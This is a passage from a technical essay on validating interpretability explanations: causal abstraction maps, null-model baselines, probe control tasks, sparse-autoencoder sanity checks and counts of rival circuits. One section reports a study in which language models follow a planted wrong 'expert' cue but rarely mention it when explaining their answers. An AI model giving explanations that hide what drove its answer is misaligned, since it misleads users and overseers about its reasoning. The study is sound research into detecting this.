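We could instead allow any kind of map but penalize complex ones. The idea is that a simple map can't supply much of the answer, so more of its success must come from the network. Researchers who train probes have plotted a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and have also added the description length of the probe to that of its errors.

This penalty works well against a map that is just a long list. If we write out the crosswise map as 240 separate answers, it takes about as many bits as the results it predicts. But we can also describe the map in one sentence: it works out the crosswise method's answer, then writes in activations that produce it. Such a map needn't be much longer than the algorithm it contains. The penalty is therefore smallest for simple algorithms, which are the ones researchers usually propose. The d1/d2 map needs only one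 XNOR and would probably pass.

A strict penalty on complex maps also counts against a correct explanation if the network's encoding really is complicated. We have no rule for how many points of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) should justify adding another layer to the map.

The trade-off also depends on how well researchers train their maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on an untrained Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the error hardly moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Somebody who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the match needed a more powerful map. They also tested five versions of the 410M model, trained from different random seeds, and found no good match for one version that had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

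### Natural states

Some philosophers would exclude gerrymandered mappings by requiring that the physical states they use be natural. For a network, we could make this requirement precise by allowing interventions to produce only activations that also occur on real inputs.

The crosswise map breaks this rule because it sets the unit m to values of 16 or more, while real inputs only give m values from 0 to 15. The d1/d2 map satisfies the rule because it only produces four combinations of d1 and d2, and the table shows that all four occur in ordinary runs.

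The rule also excludes a correct explanation. In the network with m, suppose we copy h1 and h2 from the run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (0, 0, 0, 0), which is the intervention that showed where the network holds the first comparison. This leaves m at 0, but on real inputs m is 0 only when h1 is also 0. So no input produces the patched layer, even though m has no effect on the answer. Layers of a language model retain so much detail about the text that almost any patch will create a combination that no input produces.

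Interventionism gives us no reason to care whether a map is natural. As Geiger and colleagues point out, even an unnatural map gives us perfect control over the network and lets us change one of the algorithm's variables without changing the others. If we still reject such a map, we must want something from an explanation besides control.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

That might be an account of what the network represents. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one of Geiger's co-authors, proposed three conditions, similar to those that Millière and Buckner apply to features. For an internal state R to represent a property P in a task, R must carry information about P, the system must use that information to perform the task, and R must be able to misrepresent P.

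The recovered second comparison in the d1/d2 circuit meets the information condition because it is correct on every input. It also meets the condition of use if that condition requires only that changing the comparison changes the output in the right way, a reading Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept. It fails if some later part of the circuit has to respond to the information, because the output depends on d2 alone.

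The stricter reading matches our judgements about all three maps, but it is hard to apply. Suppose we mix the two parts into e1 = d1 + d2 and e2 = d1 − d2, and let the output be (e1 − e2)/2. The output still equals d2, but both units now affect it. To see that the circuit doesn't use d1, we have to undo the mixing, which means choosing a map. This is easy with two units, but in a large network the test depends on the choice of map it was supposed to settle. A strict test could also wrongly reject a duplicate or a backup, because removing one copy leaves the behaviour unchanged.

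Requiring that a state be able to misrepresent excludes few mappings if we count any intervention that makes the state wrong. A stricter requirement is that the error help explain a wrong answer. If a fault sets d1 to 0 when both pairs match, the recovered second comparison wrongly becomes "different", but the circuit still answers "equal". In the original network, by contrast, setting h1 to 1 when both pairs match makes both the first comparison and the answer wrong.

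If we always chose the map and algorithm with the highest IIA, we would describe every mistake the network makes as part of its algorithm. Suppose a network matches the two-step algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. We would naturally say that it misrepresents the pair, but an algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the response is not a mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that to speak of misrepresentation we must sometimes prefer a less accurate match, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

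Harding's conditions therefore can't provide a restriction fully independent of the matching. If a state gets its meaning from its causal role, we need to know which algorithm the network runs before we can say what the state represents.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues propose to put no restriction on what counts as implementation and to set a higher standard for explanations. On their view, the d1/d2 circuit does implement the two-step algorithm, since we can learn from the match how to control the circuit. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we only wanted to explain one exact mapping from inputs to outputs, in one system at one time.

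Researchers rarely want only that. They see a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after further training. They often can't precisely define a task such as summarising a text. A good explanation should help with these predictions, but the d1/d2 match may not.

Suppose we train a two-step circuit and the d1/d2 circuit further on problems where the second pair consists of arrows and the first pair always matches. The two-step circuit has to learn which pairs of arrows are the same. Its existing last step can then handle arrows next to a first pair that doesn't match. The d1/d2 circuit has no separate second comparison, so it has to learn what d2 should be for combinations of all four objects, and training on matching first pairs doesn't determine its answers when the first pair doesn't match. If we had explained its behaviour with the two-step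 algorithm, we would have overestimated how well it would do on those problems.

We should compare an explanation's predictions with what the network does rather than with the correct answers, because an explanation can be right even if it implies that the network sometimes fails. For example, if a child matches pairs of faces but fails with arrows, we might conclude that the child's method works only for some kinds of object.

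I don't think every new input is a test of this kind. In the six-object task, each object was a list of random numbers, and Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on new lists. The non-linear maps still matched networks to the wrong algorithm almost perfectly. New inputs drawn the same way as the old ones may not separate the rivals, so the test needs inputs that differ in a way the map couldn't have been fitted to.

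### Names the map has never seen

Sutter and colleagues came closer to such a test in an additional experiment on indirect object identification. In their main experiments, the training and test data for the map shared names but no sentences. In the additional experiment, they used different names for training and testing, and applied the maps to the middle of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

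| Model | Non-linear map, names seen in training | Non-linear map, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Perfect match | No match found |
| Fully trained | Near-perfect match | Perfect match |

The failure on new names mentioned in the last section affects only the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map transferred perfectly to new names, and the linear map's IIA was also reasonably high. This matters for the non-linear representation dilemma because testing on new names distinguished the two models without restricting the map.

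This is probably because the untrained model has no general procedure for outputting a name from the prompt. The map has to learn which activations produce "Juana", and that doesn't help it produce names that weren't in its training data. A trained model can already output either name, so the map only has to learn how to switch between them.

The result makes it much harder to argue that any network would have passed, but it doesn't show that the trained model stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. A flexible map could work out the order itself and then change something else that the model uses. Sutter and colleagues didn't test a rival algorithm on this task, so we don't know whether one would have transferred to new names just as well.

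### Predicting when a model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the link between mechanisms and prediction more directly. They located causal variables inside language models, then used those variables to predict whether the models' outputs would be correct. The tasks included manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions.

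They proposed two methods. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the algorithm's key variables are present when the model processes an input, and value probing uses the values of those variables to make the prediction. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a new version might state the price in Turkish lira. We have a reason to expect a right answer if the model handles the new price with the same variables as before, and a reason to doubt it if those variables don't take on suitable values.

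Huang and colleagues measured success by the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct output higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Both methods did well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they outperformed methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

This supports Geiger and colleagues' view that finding the right variables can help predict behaviour beyond the data used to find them. It is weaker support for choosing linear maps, because Huang and colleagues used no other kind. They compared causal features with other features, so we can't infer how variables found with a non-linear map would have done. Predicting that an answer will be wrong is also a weaker test of an explanation than predicting which wrong answer the model will give.

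### Recodings that keep their causal meaning

Two researchers may find different maps that both pass a good test. We then need to know whether the maps are rival explanations or the same explanation encoded differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer this for a case in which we already know which group of coordinates, or block, holds each variable.

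They prove that we can recode each block internally in any invertible way, and move coordinates around if we track which block each belongs to, without spoiling any match built on those blocks. Any other recoding spoils at least one such match. Whether a recoding mixes blocks is separate from whether it is linear, since the permitted recodings can be arbitrarily non-linear, while a rotation that mixes two blocks can spoil a match.

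Their main example closely resembles the d1/d2 circuit. It starts with two variables, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It replaces x1 with y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ, and renames x2 as y2. Setting x1 to 0 then means copying the current value of y2 into y1, so the value written depends on the run. In the d1/d2 circuit, setting the first comparison to "same" likewise means writing the current second comparison into d2.

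Requiring an intervention to always write the same values into the network's units would exclude the rotation we wanted to keep along with the bad maps. To set a to 1 under the rotation, we have to set u to 1 + b, which depends on the run just as the values written under the bad maps do. We can use the theorem to decide which differences between maps to ignore once we have the blocks, but not to decide which blocks are right. Even then there are exceptions, because a recoding that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular match.

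Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference model and ten others on synthetic data with two main variables, each held in a block of two coordinates. They continued with only the four that reconstructed the data well enough. When they changed a variable in the reference model and translated the edit into these four, the normalized error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The models' design matched the way the data was made, and the researchers had labelled examples of both variables, so the result is weak evidence about how easily anyone could find such blocks in a language model.

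*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders. Individual features may change from one training run to another, while the subspaces they occupy stay reproducible. If so, explanations based on whole subspaces should be more stable than those based on single features. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice among neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis, and revising it if the mechanism turns out to be stable at a different level.

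A stricter definition of a match rules out the d1/d2 match only if we also forbid recoding the circuit. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a version in which each step of the algorithm must correspond to a piece of the network that does the same job. The d1/d2 circuit fails this test because no piece of it works out the second comparison from x3 and x4 alone. But if we recode the circuit first, it becomes identical to the two-step algorithm and passes. If we forbid recoding, we again lose variables that a network spreads over several units. The paper leaves open how often typical matches meet its definition.

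### Saying which interventions count

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what quantity they want to measure, which interventions they allow, and which hypotheses would remain indistinguishable afterwards (an "equivalence class"). For example, if every change of sentiment in a dataset comes with a change of topic, a method trained on that data can recover the combination but not sentiment or topic separately, even with more data of the same kind.

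The d1/d2 circuit shows why a claim has to specify which interventions it allows. If we allow only patches to the circuit's own parts, copying d1 refutes the two-step algorithm, because the output doesn't change as the algorithm predicts. If we allow patches through any recoding, the one-step and two-step accounts are in the same equivalence class, so even a perfect score is no reason to prefer either.

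Even when researchers state all this, the effect of an intervention can mislead them about a part's role. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its immediate effect is a poor guide to the region's own function. Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a part's role by deriving predictions that rival accounts don't share, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. In the d1/d2 circuit, that would mean checking whether changing d1 affects anything after it.

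## Comparing explanations against random networks and shuffled labels

The rules in the last section limit how freely a researcher may match a network to an algorithm. Researchers can also catch an explanation that fits too easily by applying the same method where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights or data with shuffled labels. If the explanation fits as well there as on the trained network, its original success is no evidence that training produced the mechanism. Researchers call the randomized network or dataset a null model. The untrained Pythia models that perfectly matched an algorithm for continuing English sentences were null models.

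### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's classification. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. A map that outlines a bird may therefore look convincing regardless of what the network has learned.

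"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. The second trains a new copy of the network on images with shuffled labels, so the copy can only memorize which label goes with which image. In the paper's experiments, such copies got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives the same map for the original network and the copy, it can't be explaining how images relate to labels. For example, a method can't be explaining a diagnosis if it highlights the same regions of a CT scan for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

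The plain gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's score for a class, and it changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient the same way but discards negative values as it passes back through the ReLU units. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized.

The results were less clear for methods that multiply the gradient by the input. If a network computes w1x1 + w2x2, its gradient is (w1, w2) and the product is (w1x1, w2x2). Wherever a pixel is 0, the product is 0 whatever the weights are, so the map of a white digit on a black background always shows the digit's outline. Randomizing the weights mostly scrambled the signs. The maps still resembled the originals when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they included them, the correlation fell to about zero almost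 as soon as they randomized the top layers. A comparison with a null model therefore also depends on how we measure similarity.

The result of the test also depends on the images. If an image contains only one object, a good method may highlight that object for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained one network to recognize a digit and another to recognize a shape, so the correct map differed between the networks. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so guided backpropagation's earlier failure doesn't show that it ignores the network in every setting.

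The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

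### Control tasks for probes

Probes have a similar problem. Suppose we train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the probe could memorize that "walk" is a verb without using any grammatical information encoded in the activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. They then measured the probe's selectivity:

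selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A high score on both tasks suggests that the probe is good at memorizing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later reported that a linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 40.81 percentage points, while a more flexible probe with a hidden layer had 24.43. Hewitt and Liang recommended choosing probe settings that maximize selectivity.

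The same comparison cast doubt on selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* proposed a new method that gets its answers by prompting the language model. This method scored as the least selective, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to control tasks' assumption that the model's activations can't contain any information about random tags, so a probe's score on them must come from the probe alone.

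The pair-matching network shows why the assumption can fail. Suppose a probe memorizes the most common label among the inputs that produce each state of the first hidden layer. For all 16 inputs, it correctly predicts whether the first pair matches. For a control task, we label each input by coin toss. The layer has only nine states, because it can't distinguish a pair of 0s from a pair of 1s, so the probe can't always memorize every random label. Its average accuracy on the control task is about 80%, which gives it a selectivity of about 20 points. If we add the unit m, which has a different value on every input, the same probe can memorize all 16 random labels and its selectivity falls to zero, even though the layer represents the first comparison exactly as before. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how much irrelevant detail the layer retains.

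Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to control tasks. A control task gives each word one fixed tag, even though real words can be ambiguous. The best possible model for it just memorizes the tags and guesses the most common one for words it hasn't seen, so the control task is a very different problem from the real one. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the control tasks but compared description lengths as well as accuracy. Researchers still use selectivity, including for the African languages in the 2025 study.

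### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often have a language model describe each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the features would look less interpretable if the network had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

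| Version | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the weights from before training |
| Re-randomized | They redrew all weights at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | As above, but they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred |

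They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe what activated each one. The model was then shown texts with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those words activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomized versions scored worse than the trained version in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The control has all the trained weights but lacks a consistent vector for each word, so its low score suggests that the scores depended more on recognizing words than on anything the later layers had learned.

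The features support this reading. One feature of a fully randomized model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic description said it was about people or entities with authority. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while in the randomized ones it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. So the autoencoders found something extra in trained models, but the average score didn't show it.

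Results from other settings are more favourable to the usual scores. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and another in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare the way individual words are. They first circulated their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title emphasizes the metrics instead.

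*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a follow-up by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), keeps the trained network and randomizes parts of the autoencoder. In its best-known results, on real language models, ordinary autoencoders score 0.90 for interpretability and partly random ones score 0.87. The respective scores are 0.72 and 0.69 for probing with single features, and 0.72 and 0.73 for editing facts in the model.

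These figures make the random baselines look stronger than some of them are. The most successful baseline starts each feature's direction at random but lets training turn it by up to 37 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8. In the 2,304-dimensional space of the main model they studied, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. A turn of 37 degrees can raise its cosine similarity with that feature from about 0 to 0.6, so this baseline can still learn a good deal. The stricter baselines fix either the directions or the patterns of inputs that activate each feature:

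| Score | Ordinary autoencoder | Fixed random directions | Fixed random activation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different autoencoder designs and settings, so we should compare only within a row. Reconstruction and editing distinguish the autoencoders, but probing hardly does, perhaps because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

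### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. If we test 1,000 locations that contain only noise, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by accident, we should expect about 50 false positives.

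*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect by searching a randomly initialized BERT, an early language model, for activity that correlates with the sentiment of film reviews. The standard correction for multiple tests would remove these weak correlations. It doesn't help when a probe on a random network is reliably better than guessing, because the result isn't a fluke. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing:

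1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Choose a family of null models that lack the mechanism but otherwise resemble the network.
3. Run the whole method on each null model, including any training or searching, and record its best explanation's score.
4. Count how many null models score at least as high as the real network, and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (1 + number of null models)

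Suppose a probe on the trained network is 84% accurate, and we train the same kind of probe on each of 99 random networks. If none of those probes reaches 84%, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four do, p is 5/100, or 0.05, and if 30 do, it is 0.31. In all three cases the original probe's accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but in the last case we have little reason to attribute that accuracy to the network's training.

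We add 1 because the real network counts as one of the 100. If the real network were another draw from the null family, each of the 100 would be equally likely to have the highest score, and the real network would have at most a 5% chance of scoring in the top five. Without the extra 1, p could be zero, a value that 99 comparisons can't justify.

The test doesn't automatically correct for searching. If we test 12 layers separately, the usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. With 99 null models, p can't go below 0.01, so no layer could pass. We would need at least 239 null models. Alternatively, we could record only the best layer's score in each network, real or random, and run one test on those scores.

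*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models each:

| What the probe predicts | Null models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, from BERT | Random weights | Every layer easily beat guessing, but none beat the null models |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Random weights | Only the middle layers beat the null models |
| Coordinates of places, from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters | Random layers with trained embeddings | The final layers clearly beat the null models |

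Despite the sentiment result, BERT's layers may contain information about sentiment beyond what a random network passes on. BERT's advantage over the null models grew in the later layers, and a test with more reviews might have detected it.

### A direction fitted to shuffled labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses null models to test a claim about how language models explain their own answers. Each model answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the cue when explaining their answers. The computation that produces the explanation might use the cue without mentioning it, or construct a plausible reason from the answer alone.

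One experiment looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh compared activations on pairs of prompts that differed only in the cue, fitted a direction v to the differences, and erased it on new questions:

h_new = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activation vector and v has length 1. The effect is how far the erasure moves the model's next-word probabilities, just before it starts its explanation, towards their values when the cue names the other option. A value of 1 means the erasure has the same effect as changing the cue.

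In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions explained about 95% of the variance in the differences on new questions. Erasing them had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but this was clearly above zero and larger than the effect of erasing random directions with the same statistical spread as the model's activations. A researcher who made only this comparison might have concluded that the explanation used the cue.

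The second null model repeats the fitting procedure after shuffling the labels for which option each training prompt named. Directions fitted to these shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The study's criterion required this share to be reliably below 50%, so the claim failed. The erasures were similar in size, so a larger edit doesn't explain the high share.

The null model gives good evidence that the effect isn't specific to the two options the direction supposedly represents, but weaker evidence that the effect has nothing to do with the cue. Scrambling changes the labels, but the procedure still fits its direction to real differences between activations under different cues. The resulting direction is a mixture of those differences, so it may still carry information about the cue. Even if scrambling reverses the direction, the result is the same, because erasing −v has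 exactly the same effect as erasing v. The null model is also imperfect because scrambling changes which pairs of options occur together in the training data, as Eftekharizadeh points out.

None of the three models met the criterion. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the direction had no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, only replacing the cue's value along the direction had a clear effect, which was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion for replacement but not for erasure. However, the replacements along the fitted direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled-label directions and about twelve times as large as those along the random ones. Edits can differ in size even when every direction has a length of 1, because the activations may vary more along one direction than another.

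A patching experiment in the same study needed a different null model. Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation moved the output by 0.194, while copying them from a run in which the cue named a different option moved it by 0.189. Most of the effect came from inserting any activations at all, and the remaining difference was indistinguishable from zero. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments haven't shown that the explanations use the cue, since the models might use it in a way the interventions missed.

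### Matching the null model to the claim

A null model should lack what the claim is about and keep as much of the rest as possible.

| Claim | Suitable null model | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Training produced this structure | The same architecture with random weights | The architecture and the inputs |
| The layers add to what the embeddings contain | Random layers with trained embeddings | The information in the embeddings |
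| Individual units hold the information | The same layer after a random rotation | Everything a linear probe can read |
| The network learned how images relate to labels | A network trained on shuffled labels | The images and the training procedure |
| A direction represents a particular variable | A direction fitted to shuffled labels | The activations and the fitting procedure |

The wrong null model can make a test useless. The units u = a + b and v = a − b from earlier are, apart from scale, a rotation of the distances a and b. A linear probe can recover a equally well from either pair, so comparing the layer with its rotated version can't support the claim that the layer linearly encodes a, even if the claim is true. The same comparison is a good test of the claim that a single unit encodes a, because that claim is true of the original layer and false of the rotated one.

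A null model can also be too easy to beat. On several measures, the untrained Pythia models differed more from the trained models than the re-randomized ones did. Heap and colleagues think this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and the re-randomized models keep the trained size. If we compared a trained model only with its untrained version, we might mistake a difference in weight size for a learned mechanism.

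### What random networks contain

One objection to all of these tests is that a random network can preserve structure from its input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where D assigns each feature a direction and z lists how strongly each feature is present, with most entries zero. A random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, which gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few features present, so a sparse autoencoder may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with ReLU units could make their inputs look even sparser. Random layers can preserve other structure too. In the test on place names, a linear probe explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, and still about 38% after a full stack of random layers.

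An explanation that does equally well on a random network may therefore be true of both the random network and the trained one. "This feature responds to the word 'Stark'" correctly describes a feature of a random model, and it is substantive in the sense that it would lose support if we changed "Stark" to "small". The result on the random network doesn't count against this description, but it does undermine the further claim that the model learned the feature.

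*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how much the trained network adds to the null model. This suits claims about learning, but it can undervalue information that a network uses without having to compute it. If a trained model answers geography questions using information already in its embeddings, its layers might add nothing to the probe's score. We have to intervene on that information to find out whether the model uses it.

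### Why beating a null model isn't enough

Beating a null model doesn't show that the network uses the information either. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it. In the pair-matching network, a probe on h5 would beat any null model whose activity is unrelated to the inputs, even though no other part of the network uses h5's output.

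An explanation can also score well and still be mostly wrong. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, whereas always predicting the average would have explained none. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

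Finally, a p-value compares an explanation with a null model, not with other explanations. The claim that h1 alone holds the first comparison is false, but it correctly predicts 176 of the 256 interchange interventions. Suppose the null models are 99 networks whose answer to each intervention is a coin toss. They will agree with the claim 128 times on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Since 176 is six standard deviations above that average, almost certainly none of them will reach it, and p will be 0.01. The true claim, that h1 and h2 hold the comparison together, predicts all 256 correctly and also gets 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 null models. Even the claim that h1 and h3 hold it together, which is right 146 times, would usually get a p-value below 0.05.

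## Rival circuits that pass the same tests

To find out how many other explanations would fit the trained network equally well, we have to keep the network fixed and replace the circuit or the algorithm. A comparison with random networks doesn't measure this.

Even the pair-matching network can have rival circuits. Earlier we added a unit d that duplicates h1, so that a = h1 + h2 + d. The network still gets all 16 answers right if we delete d, or if we delete h1 instead. Someone who tests circuits by running them on their own would therefore give a perfect score to both "h1 and h2 hold the first comparison" and "d and h2 hold the first comparison".

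An interchange intervention in the full network rules out both claims. If we copy h1 and h2 from the run on (0, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (1, 0, 0, 0), d stays at 1 and the network still outputs "unequal", but the algorithm's output would be "equal". We have to copy all three units to get "equal". The number of rival circuits therefore depends on the test as well as the network.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

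Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

Researchers can search for explanations in two ways. In a circuit-first search, they look for a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour and then work out what algorithm that part implements. In an algorithm-first search, such as distributed alignment search, they propose an algorithm and then look for places in the network that could hold its variables.

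Méloux and colleagues trained a network on exclusive or (XOR) to count the explanations each search allows. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could run every possible circuit separately. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a low range and a high range. A reading was valid if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In the algorithm-first search, they tried only two algorithms. Both could be placed in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways. They didn't count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new explanation.

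A smaller example shows how one circuit can have several readings. Suppose a layer has two units, p = x1 + 2x2 and q = 2x1 + x2, and later layers compute XOR from their sum:

| Input (x1, x2) | p | q | p + q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose we count p as "true" whenever it is above 0, and q as "true" only when it is 3. Then p computes "or", q computes "and", and the output is "or, but not and", which is XOR. But reading p as "and" and q as "or" would fit every row of the table equally well.

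Interventions can rule out both readings. If we copy q from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0), the sum is 3 and the network outputs 1. If p were "or" and q were "and", the output would be 0, because "or" would still be false. Copying p instead rules out the other reading in the same way.

Méloux and colleagues checked their circuit readings only against activations from ordinary runs, so testing with interventions might rule out many of the 45,543 readings. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed interchange interventions.

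When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates, increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit-first explanations from 38 to 910,000, and of algorithm-first explanations from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are too low, because Méloux and colleagues left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which is what we would expect if the extra tasks left the network with less spare capacity.

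They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers, which had only three units each. These layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Attaching any of them to the unaltered earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits too.

Choosing the smallest circuit would not have singled out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more unit.

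### Causal scrubbing

Researchers had already tried to make such tests stricter. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a standard procedure for turning a hypothesis about a network into an experiment. The idea is to replace activations in every way that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true, then check whether the network still performs as well:

1. Write the algorithm as a series of steps, and say which part of the network corresponds to each step.
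2. Pick a reference input at random, start at the output, and work backwards.
3. For each part that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's values, pick another input at random that gives the same value, and use the part's activation from that input. Do the same for the parts that feed into it.
4. For each part that is supposedly irrelevant, use its activation from any random input.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the average performance with that of the original network.

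Suppose we hypothesize that h1 and h2 hold the first comparison in the original pair-matching network, and h3 and h4 hold the second. If the reference input is (1, 0, 0, 0), we can take h1 and h2 from (0, 1, 1, 1), because its first pair doesn't match either. We can take h3 and h4 from any input whose second pair matches. The answer stays "unequal", and scrubbing doesn't change any of the other 15 answers either.

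Suppose instead that h1 alone holds the first comparison. Then h2 should be irrelevant, so we can take its value from any input. When the first pair matches, there is a 1/4 chance that h2 is 1, which makes the answer wrong. When the pair doesn't match, the answer is wrong if h1 and h2 are both 0, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The scrubbed network is therefore right 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the original.

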